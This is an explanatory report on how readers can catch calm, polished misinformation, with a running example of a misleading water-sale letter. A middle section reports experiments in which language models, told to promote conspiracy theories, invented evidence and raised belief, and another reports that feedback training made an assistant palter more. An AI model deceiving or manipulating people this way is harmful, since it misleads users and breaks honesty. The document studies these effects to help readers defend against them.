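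### When the trick is missing

The water message leaves out nine towns, but it uses none of the five techniques. It doesn't contradict itself, blame or insult anyone, or claim that selling is the only alternative to burst pipes. Roozenbeek and colleagues couldn't test whether a video about one technique protects people against another.

A letter that relied on a faulty argument might be easier to catch. "We can sell the company or watch the network fail" is a false dichotomy, even in a calm tone, and the video on false dichotomies had the largest effects both in the experiments and on YouTube. Training that covers faulty arguments is more useful against calm text than training that covers angry words.

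Training doesn't seem to make readers examine calm writing more closely. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026), about half of 521 UK adults watched a video on emotional manipulation, with climate examples such as changing "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed and rated headlines from 1 (not manipulative at all) to 7 (very manipulative).

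| Headlines | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Doom-laden | 4.40 | 5.34 |
| Standard | 3.31 | 3.33 |

O'Boyle and colleagues rightly count the second row as a success, because the training didn't make people cynical about climate news in general. But if a misleading headline had used standard wording, trained readers would presumably have been no warier of it than untrained readers. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it didn't sort the headlines into true and false.

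People also have to remember to use the training. Experiments so far have usually reminded them by asking about manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) instead put the emotional language video partway through a simulated feed and asked people to browse as they normally would. Across four experiments with 3,832 people, they measured likes, shares and time spent on each post.

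When the feed contained real posts, the video made no reliable difference to how people treated emotional ones. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed mixed several manipulation techniques from the earlier research. It reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts only when the feed contained no other kind of manipulative post, and the effect was small (d = 0.16).

Some simulations have been more encouraging. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK real misinformation posts and found that inoculation reduced engagement with them more than labelling posts as false did. O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people shared doom-laden headlines less after training. However, participants had just watched a video with climate examples, and two-thirds of the headlines in their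 feed were about the climate, so they had a strong hint about where to apply the training.

Sharing is a limited measure of what the resident needs, because she isn't deciding whether to pass the letter on, and people can believe a post without sharing it. The finding that people seldom apply a lesson about manipulation without a reminder is still relevant to her, since a polite letter from a residents' group contains no reminder.

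### A trial with machine-written health messages

Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, tested emotional inoculation on text from a language model. They randomly assigned 378 people in Taiwan to four groups. One learned to recognise fear appeals, false urgency and excessive promises. Another learned to use fact-checking services, a third learned how AI works, and a control group read about travel. The lessons took 15 to 20 minutes including practice, and everyone judged six health messages before and after.

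Emotional inoculation improved accuracy the most, by 6.8 percentage points more than fact-checking and 11.6 points more than learning about AI. The participants also found the task less demanding afterwards. The basic design is sound, with random assignment, a control group and a test before and after.

Chen and Chiu's trial provides no evidence about honest or calm messages, and it can't measure false alarms, because every message was false and most were emotional. The researchers told GPT-4 to write in the style of messages on LINE, a chat app popular in Taiwan, and to include emotional manipulation, made-up citations and appeals to share. These messages had two or three emojis each, and one type claimed that lemon water prevents 90% of cancers. The human-written messages came from fact-checkers' collections of false ones.

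"Accuracy" also appears to mean telling machine-written messages from human-written ones, with three of each in the test. If so, the score doesn't measure whether people detected misinformation. It would also be unclear why a lesson on emotional appeals would help, since Chen and Chiu matched the machine and human messages for persuasion strategies. The lesson on excessive promises may have helped by drawing attention to precise figures such as "90%", which only the machine versions contained.

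On a six-message test, a gain of 11.6 points is about two-thirds of one message. Finding out whether the training helps people judge machine-written text would require a trial that includes honest messages and some calm, misleading ones.

### Extreme claims

The lemon-water message is well spelled, but its claim is absurd. A check for extreme claims catches it because the reader already knows something about cancer. She is in effect asking how likely the claim seemed before she read it, and expecting better evidence if it seemed unlikely. This is sensible, but it depends on what she already believes, as it did for readers in the trial of Facebook's tips.

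The water message contains no such claim, so the check finds nothing. The resident has no reason to be surprised that bills fell in four towns, and half the town may agree with the recommendation to vote yes.

An argument can also travel a long way in small steps. Suppose a letter argues that the pipes are failing, that repairs can't wait, that the council can't borrow enough, that a private buyer would invest more, that investment would cut leaks, and that fewer leaks would mean lower bills. The resident might reasonably give each step a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. None of them is extreme. The chance that all six are right is:

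0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The conclusion is only slightly more likely than not to be true, though the reader agreed with every sentence leading to it. A writer who wants to avoid the check can also soften the conclusion from "bills will collapse" to "bills may well fall" and lose little that matters, because both versions recommend the same vote.

Some extreme claims are true. An accurate letter warning that the tap water contains dangerous levels of lead would sound alarming because the danger is real.

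### When honest people are angry

Suppose a neighbour has found out about the other nine towns and puts this invented note through the resident's door:

> They LEFT THIS OUT! Bills went UP in NINE towns that sold their water. My mum can't afford that. Please, please vote NO!

Everything in the note is true, and it includes the fact that the calm letter hid, but it also has capitals, exclamation marks, a hint of accusation and an appeal to pity. If the resident judges by tone, she will trust the campaign instead of the neighbour.

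Training can reinforce this mistake. One headline in the YouTube trial described a sick pensioner who was "given TERRIBLE medical care only after ENORMOUS wait". Viewers got the answer right if they identified the emotional language. Roozenbeek and colleagues accept that such language isn't necessarily manipulative, and a family that had been through this might well use the same words.

The results from Phillips and colleagues' third experiment give a rough idea of when it pays to distrust emotional wording. It lowered belief by 0.35 points for false headlines, which is a gain in accuracy, and by 0.14 points for true ones, which is a loss. If *p* is the share of headlines that are false, and a point of belief counts the same either way, the gain outweighs the loss when:

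0.35*p* > 0.14(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above about 29%. Half the headlines in the experiment were false. As Phillips and colleagues point out, most people see far more true news than false, so in daily life their distrust of emotional wording may lead them to reject more true claims than false ones.

Negative language can also hurt people who write corrections. X shows a Community Note to everyone only if a varied group of users rates it helpful. Phillips and colleagues found that the chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 63% for notes with little negative language (7%) to 49% for notes with a lot (60%). Angry notes may also be worse in other ways, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Still, a volunteer who sounds furious about a dangerous lie seems less likely to get the correction seen.

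Readers' politics also affect what they call manipulative. In O'Boyle and colleagues' study, untrained right-leaning participants rated standard climate headlines about as manipulative (4.00 on average) as untrained left-leaning participants rated doom-laden ones (3.99). Training raised the ratings of doom-laden headlines in both groups. Trained participants also reported such headlines to the platform more often, an average of 0.23 times each compared with 0.06. If some of those headlines accurately described a serious danger, these effects would harm people who were trying to warn others.

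Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers may take emotional language as a sign of less education or a lower social class. A check on tone would then favour people who have learned to write like officials, or who can pay someone to do it. The neighbour could now use a language model to turn her note into three measured paragraphs for free. The resident would probably find that version more believable, though the facts about the nine towns would be the same.

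## Testing the facts and reasoning inside the text

Close reading gives limited protection against a persuasive text. In experiments with nearly 4,000 people, most language models could argue for a conspiracy theory about as effectively as against it. Telling a model to use only true claims cut its success at promoting the theories by about two-thirds. The model still had some effect, probably because true statements can mislead too. A reader who doesn't check other sources can't tell whether a figure is accurate, but she can often see that the text gives nothing to compare it with.

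The resident asks whether each statement in the water message fits what she already knows and whether the recommendation follows from those statements.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for and against believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half, and everyone rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

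The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: without the usual safeguards (1,092 people) | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
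| Study 2: standard version (814 people) | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: standard version, true claims only (818 people) | 4.55 points | 10.98 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

These are changes from before the chat to after it. The studies had no control group because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

In Studies 1 and 2, the difference between how much the model raised belief in the theory and how much it lowered it could easily be due to chance, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. In Study 1, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more in that case, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theory. The usual safeguards did little to stop the standard GPT-4o from promoting the theory, which it tried to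 do in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

One participant in Study 2 began with 49% confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the claim and supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. Few people moved that far, but everyone in the study had started out undecided.

The participants were fairly well placed to read critically because they had just written down their own reasons for doubt. Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies and estimated each person's total swing, which is how much their belief in the theory would rise if the model argued for it plus how much it would fall if the model argued against it. The swing averaged 39.1 points in the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least. Frequent users of AI were more resistant, people who trusted AI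 were less resistant, and education increased resistance only slightly.

### When the model had to use true claims

The truth-only instruction weakened the case for the conspiracy theories in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began by giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect in Study 2, raising belief by nearly 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in persuasion largely to the conversations where the model changed sides, but by these figures, weaker arguments explain about half of it.

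A few false claims remained in Study 3, but they probably don't account for the rise in belief. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 5 points. In the equivalent quarter of Studies 1 and 2, it rose by about 11 points, nearly as much as in those studies overall. A fact-checker would have found little to object to in these conversations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, though, because the most accurate conversations may also have been about the most plausible theories.

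### Newer models, corrections and public posts

In Study 4, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models then among the most advanced. The instructions again allowed invented evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Conversations where it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
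| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so its developer's safeguards had roughly the same kind of effect as the truth-only prompt, but a stronger one. The other three models followed the instruction. Claude persuaded people at least as much as Grok and Gemini did, though its share of false claims was about half theirs, so a higher share of false claims didn't mean more persuasion.

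Corrections worked well. When participants had heard the case for the theory, the researchers told them after the chat that the model might have used false information. A second model, given the whole conversation, then rebutted the false claims. In Study 1, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99% finished at 10%.

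These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had read, and disclosed that the first model's text was meant to mislead. The resident will get no such correction before the vote. A correction that rebuts false claims would also have less to rebut if the claims were true.

In Study 4, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it dropped by 23.9 percentage points. When they had argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, just short of statistical significance, and showed no clear change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where a false claim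 can damage their reputation. That caution wouldn't protect the resident, because she votes in private.

### Two opposite results on how people rated the model

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people preferred the misleading model. In Study 1, participants rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory). They also thought it gave them more new information and was less adversarial, and they rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Study 2 found the same pattern. But when Costello and colleagues took all four studies together and included only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the model that argued against the theory was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher.

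Both results could be correct, since the pooled analysis adds two studies and combines four ratings into one. But Studies 1 and 2 supply about half of the pooled conversations and favoured the misleading model by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so the other half would have had to favour the honest side by about 0.7 standard deviations. That is a larger gap than any the paper reports for a single rating. A reversed label in one of the analyses would also explain the conflict. The paper's abstract and discussion mention only the first result.

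Neither version suggests that people were reacting to false claims. In the pooled analysis, the difference in ratings was about the same whether the model had made many false claims or few. The debater experiments likewise found a near-zero correlation between false claims and feeling lied to.

### How true statements mislead

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) distinguish paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, from lying and lying by omission. Their example is a recruiter who has interviewed ten people and found only one, Claire, who can do the job. The recruiter lies if he tells her that three others would be just as welcome. He lies by omission if Claire remarks that there must be many good candidates and he keeps quiet. He palters if he tells her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and the ten strongest got interviews. Claire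 then concludes that she is easy to replace and may accept a lower salary.

Paltering works because people expect a speaker to mention what is relevant. If a letter about selling a water company describes four towns, readers will assume that those towns are fairly typical and wrongly conclude that bills usually fall after a sale, even though that claim appears nowhere in the letter. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages, therefore judges a message by how far the interpretation it encourages is from the one the evidence supports, even if every sentence is true.

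Leaving facts out is only one way to mislead readers. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how models with a goal distort true facts, cites earlier findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret a text. For example, a leak rate of "31.4%" may seem more carefully measured than "about a third".

Rogers and colleagues report that people who palter, or mislead with true statements, tend to think it more ethical than lying, but people who discover they have been misled this way judge it about as harshly as a lie. A campaigner who would never invent a figure might therefore be comfortable choosing the four towns.

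Paltering is also hard to identify, even for someone looking for it. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and models tried to persuade others to pick a wrong answer. Judges labelled the persuaders' statements and agreed less about which ones were misleading than about any other label. Their agreement on that label was 0.36 and 0.44, on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But false statements were more common than misleading ones, so checking individual claims would still have caught a good deal.

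Models can also palter, or mislead with true statements, without being told to deceive anyone. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how an AI assistant affected people's decisions in a marketplace task, before and after extra training on human feedback, a standard method that uses people's ratings to shape a model's answers. On the study's measure of how well the decisions turned out, the loss associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89. After the training, paltering did more harm than empty rhetoric, vague wording or unverified claims.

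### Hospital patients and the missing denominator

In an invented example, 90% of a city's 1,000,000 people have had a vaccine. Over one winter, 1 in 10,000 vaccinated people and 5 in 10,000 unvaccinated people go into hospital with the disease. The two groups are otherwise alike.

| Group | People | Risk | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 |
| Unvaccinated | 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 50 |
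| Everyone | 1,000,000 | | 140 |

Someone could write a calm leaflet correctly reporting that 64% of the patients (90 of 140) were vaccinated and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. The vaccine cut the risk by 80%, and without it the city would have had 500 patients instead of 140. But many readers of the leaflet would conclude that the vaccine doesn't work, or even that it does harm.

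Asking "out of how many?" exposes the problem. There were 90 patients among 900,000 vaccinated people and 50 among only 100,000 unvaccinated people. The leaflet's denominator is the 140 patients, which is wrong for judging risk because it leaves out everyone who stayed well.

The general formula is:

vaccinated share of patients = *v* × *a* ÷ [*v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*]

Here *v* is the share of people who have had the vaccine, *a* is the risk for vaccinated people and *b* is the risk for the rest. If the risks stay the same, the vaccine is equally good however many people have had it, but vaccinated people make up 17% of the patients when half the city has had it and 95% when 99% of the city has.

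If the vaccine did nothing, *a* and *b* would be equal and 90% of the patients would be vaccinated, the same share as in the whole city. The leaflet's 64% is well below that, which is evidence that the vaccine works, but a reader needs the 90% figure to see this. With real data she would also need people's ages, since older people are often more likely both to be vaccinated and to fall seriously ill.

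The same question works on the water message. Bills fell in four towns out of the 13 that sold, or 31%.

### True headlines about vaccines

Misleading facts had large effects before machine-written text was common. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study in *Science* of links about COVID-19 vaccines that people saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They estimated each link's impact by multiplying two quantities:

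impact = effect on each person who saw it × number of people who saw it

VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments with 18,725 Americans. In the first, seeing one piece of misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second used 90 widely shared articles, whose headlines other people rated for qualities such as surprise and plausibility. The only quality that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers took that into account, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

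The researchers then used crowd ratings and software to predict the effects of 13,206 links, and combined the predictions with Facebook's viewing figures. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), links that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Study* reports that unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 for flagged links, a 46-fold difference.

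The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", followed by a note that US health officials were investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably read only the headline.

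The headline reports one death but not how many people were vaccinated. If 1 in 100,000 healthy adults dies unexpectedly in any two-week period, about 100 of 10 million newly vaccinated people would die within two weeks even if the vaccine were harmless. Readers can learn almost nothing from one such death until they know whether there were more deaths than expected.

The 46-fold figure is an estimate based on predicted effects for most of the links, and on people's stated intentions rather than whether they got vaccinated. But the gap is so large that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it. The newspaper also may not have meant to discourage anyone from getting vaccinated, and a doctor's death under investigation is a legitimate story.

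In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen recalls that the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about discarded military ballots, most of them votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Fact-checkers see many cases of this kind. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* sorted 214,646 fact-checked claims from 2019 to 2024 by strategy. Of these, 20.4% involved cherry-picking, or choosing the facts that suit a position and ignoring the rest, and another 11.4% lacked necessary context. The real shares may be higher, since fact-checkers have more reason to investigate a claim that looks false than one that looks true.

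### Spotting an argument that doesn't follow

The resident can also check the reasoning. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every private water company charges less, and the buyer is a private company, so it will charge less" is valid, but its first premise is false. "Bills fell in four towns, so they will fall here" is invalid, even though its premise is true.

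*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether invalid logic makes people less likely to believe a machine. In the main experiment, 589 people rated 20 true and false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, sometimes deliberately wrongly, and people could change their rating. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

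A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

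People seem to have noticed some bad arguments when the AI defended false headlines. They believed those headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. When the AI argued against true headlines, validity made no significant difference, so bad arguments worked about as well as good ones.

Even the positive result is uncertain, because each headline had only one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations were therefore about different headlines, and some of the gap may come from the headlines. A stronger test would pair each headline with both a valid and an invalid explanation.

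People who did better on a test of careful thinking, which measures whether they resist a tempting first answer, were not clearly less affected by the deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but they didn't test any training. Such training might help with a letter that openly draws a bad conclusion. The calm version of the water message, however, ends by suggesting that the four towns' experience "might be worth weighing", which is true of almost anything. It leaves the reader to make the faulty inference from those four towns to this one.

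### What a reader can still catch

The resident can't verify the letter's figures by rereading it, but she can look for what is missing from them. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, found that missing background or conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading cases. Adding the missing information, with little other rewriting, often prevented the wrong conclusion.

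Three kinds of gap are visible in the calm version of the water message.

| Gap | What the message gives | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| No denominator | Bills fell in four towns that sold | Out of how many that sold? |
| No comparison | Bills fell within three years | What happened to bills in towns that didn't sell? |
| Too vague to look up | No names, dates or source | Which towns, and when? |

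The second question matters even if the four towns are typical. Suppose their bills fell by 4%, while bills in similar towns that kept their water companies fell by 9% because electricity for the pumps got cheaper. Selling the companies might then have cost customers money, even though their bills fell.

Vague text is harder to check, and persuasive models produce a lot of it. In the first three studies by Costello and colleagues, the models made about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 were specific enough to check and relevant to the theory. The rest included context, hedges and commentary. A reader who crosses out everything she couldn't look up may find only a few usable facts in a letter that seemed full of information.

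An omission is weak evidence of manipulation, because honest writers leave things out too. A 300-word letter has no room for every town, and the neighbour's angry note mentioned the nine towns where bills rose but not the four where they fell. None of these studies measured how often honest and manipulative letters leave out the total number of cases, so nobody yet knows how well this cue distinguishes them.

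Asking the writer directly can still help. Rogers and colleagues describe a simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who didn't ask a direct question never heard about the fault. Sellers were much more likely to admit it when asked, though some lied. If the resident writes to the group and asks how many towns have sold, it can tell her about all 13, avoid the question or invent a number. Even an invented number would give her a specific claim to check against the records.

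## Leaving the page to check the source and the claims

Calm wording does little to fool a reader who looks up the sender and the main claim elsewhere. Professional fact-checkers do this quickly and well, and students can learn it in a few hours, but most people don't do it unprompted. But in five experiments, people who searched online about false news articles became more likely to believe them, apparently because many found low-quality results. Chatbots now do some of this searching, and in a July 2026 test they debunked foreign falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

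### How lateral reading works

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about its author and its claims. The name comes from the row of browser tabs that fact-checkers open across the top of the screen. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, teaches a version called SIFT, which has four steps:

1. Stop before reading closely or reacting.
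2. Investigate the source by looking up the author, group or website.
3. Find better coverage of the same subject.
4. Trace the claim to its origin, such as the report or table that a figure came from.

For the second step, NARST's *Science Education for the Internet Age* recommends looking for conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with the scientific consensus.

The International Life Sciences Institute calls itself a nonprofit that provides "science that improves health". Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that a few seconds of searching shows that giant food companies back it. The education researcher Sam Wineburg notes in Education Week (2023) that readers could not learn from the institute's own site that Mars, the maker of M&M's, had cut ties with it over "advocacy-led studies".

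Checking the source and the claims elsewhere should still work on calm writing because the reader doesn't use the wording as evidence. A campaign can use a model to make its letter more polite, but that won't change what a newspaper wrote about the campaign last year.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. Before each task, the researchers reminded participants that they could open other sites.

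In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred. The College's article was calm and looked scientific, with an abstract, references and a doctor's name. It advised schools not to single out any group of students as at particular risk.

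Another task used minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs the site through a research institute it created. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's own site mentions the firm.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
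| Never left the College's page | None | 2 of 10 | 9 of 25 |
| Time before leaving it, among those who did | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Time taken to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The historians were professional close readers, but that skill didn't help them much. Seven of the ten commented on the College's references, which they took as a sign that the article was sound. Among the students, 60% chose the College as the more reliable of the two groups.

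One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. When he came back and read that "no group should be singled out", he recognised it as an objection to protecting gay students and students of colour. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

The fact-checkers also got full marks for judging the Academy, which was what it seemed to be, so they weren't simply suspicious of everything. But both tasks suited their method, because journalists had already written about the College and the public relations firm. Perhaps nobody has written about the group that signed the water message.

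### What teaching achieves

Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* summarises a trial that randomly assigned groups of high school students to lessons in lateral reading or to their usual lessons. The trial included 499 students, according to Edutopia, and the course took six 50-minute lessons. To get full marks on one task, students had to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, what motives they might have and which other sources might challenge its claims. Andrews reports that the trained students' scores doubled, but they still earned only half the possible points.

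*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 college students who had six class sessions on lateral reading with 94 who took the ordinary version of the same civics course. Afterwards, the trained students were more likely to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy. The final test came only about two weeks after the last lessons.

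A shorter course at Georgia State University took 150 minutes in total. Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* reports that 3,488 students' scores rose by 18%. That figure compares the same students at the start and end of the semester, so other things they learned may have contributed.

Shorter training for adults has helped less. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, taught some people to look up the source and others to search for the claim. Both approaches improved discernment slightly, though some of the gains could be due to chance. Two weeks later, the control group had also improved, and the trained groups were no longer detectably better.

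*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 studies of teaching people to assess sources. The 14 studies on lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, the largest of the four approaches compared. But the result of a new study could plausibly fall between −0.34 and 1.44, so a teacher can't count on the average. Across all four approaches, training improved people's search behaviour (0.51) more than their judgements of credibility (0.29).

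*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* may be the most useful trial for a reader choosing between checks. It compared two kinds of advice in an experiment with 1,336 people. Teaching people to look for cues in the text, such as unusual formatting, made them doubt true and false news alike, whereas teaching them to consult outside sources made them believe true news more and false news less.

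Researchers don't appear to have published a trial of lateral reading on machine-written text. The College's bullying article is a fair substitute in that it was polished and calm, though a person wrote it.

### Few people do it unprompted

Only one of the 25 students in Wineburg and McGrew's study investigated the College much as the fact-checkers did. On minimumwage.com, 80% didn't look into who ran the site until the researchers told them to. Adults don't seem to do much better. Brodsky and colleagues cite research in which people rarely searched when they had the chance to verify something, and those who did usually went no further than Google's results page.

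This may be partly because schools and universities teach the opposite. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* looked at the advice 50 randomly chosen universities gave on judging online information, and nearly all recommended close reading. Even people who know to leave the page have to make the effort each time, which is the main complaint in *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026).

### When searching makes people believe more

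*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true and which were false or misleading. Studies 1 and 5 compared people who were asked to search online before judging with people who were not. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

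The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who called an article true, in percentage points.

| Study | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1: separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2: same people, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3: same people, 3–6 months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: same people, new articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
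| 5: separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In Studies 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose at least as much as belief in false ones, so searching mostly made people more willing to call any article true. The other three studies are more worrying, because searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones. In Study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one then rejected it.

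The likely cause is what researchers call a data void, a search that turns up little reliable material. When a false story is new, the only pages about it may be the original and sites that copied it. Fact-checks can take weeks, and most false stories never get one, which may be why waiting three to six months didn't help in Study 3.

In Study 5, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results that people saw. Of those searching about a false article, 38% got at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. People whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely than the control group to believe the false article, but people who saw only very reliable sites were not. The researchers didn't assign the search results at random, though, and people with weaker digital skills tended to get worse ones, so the search results may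 not explain the whole difference in belief.

### Choosing the search terms

The words people typed made a large difference to the results they saw. About 9% of searches in Study 5 copied the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of those searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of that gap came from Google returning the article itself, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

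One false article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that used "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so anyone who searched for it mostly found pages by people who already believed the story.

It therefore helps to search in words that people on both sides would use. If the resident types in a sentence from the letter, she may find only the campaign's own website. She is more likely to find the regulator's figures, or a newspaper report that covers every town, if she searches for "household water bills after sale" with the name of her region.

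Looking up a sender takes some care too. One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study typed "minimum wage.com", with a space and no other words, and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. Wineburg and McGrew suggest putting the name in quotation marks and adding words such as "funding" or "who is behind". Fact-checkers also looked over the list of results before opening any, and one skipped the first four.

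When several sites repeat the same story, the resident should check whether they got it from the same place. If they did, they count as one source.

Searching doesn't always raise belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The German trial also found no sign that searching backfired. Its participants had learned a search strategy, while Aslett and colleagues mainly encouraged people to search, which may explain the difference.

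### When there is nothing to look up

The resident may search for the group that signed the letter and find nothing. She can conclude little from that, because a real residents' group formed last month would have no record either.

A private chat with a model is even harder to check. The model's name doesn't reveal who wrote its instructions, and no fact-checker will have examined the text if nobody else has seen it. Older anonymous material was often easier to trace because someone had copied it from somewhere. Digital Inquiry Group describes an anonymous video that more than half of the teenagers in a US survey took as strong evidence of US voter fraud. Searching a few keywords was enough to find that it came from Russia. A newly written argument has no original to find, so the resident can only check its claims.

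A manipulator can also fill the gap. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, described a Russian network of 167 websites that used AI to write their content. Some had names that sounded like local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Another Russian network, Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It aimed more to influence what chatbots tell people than to attract readers.

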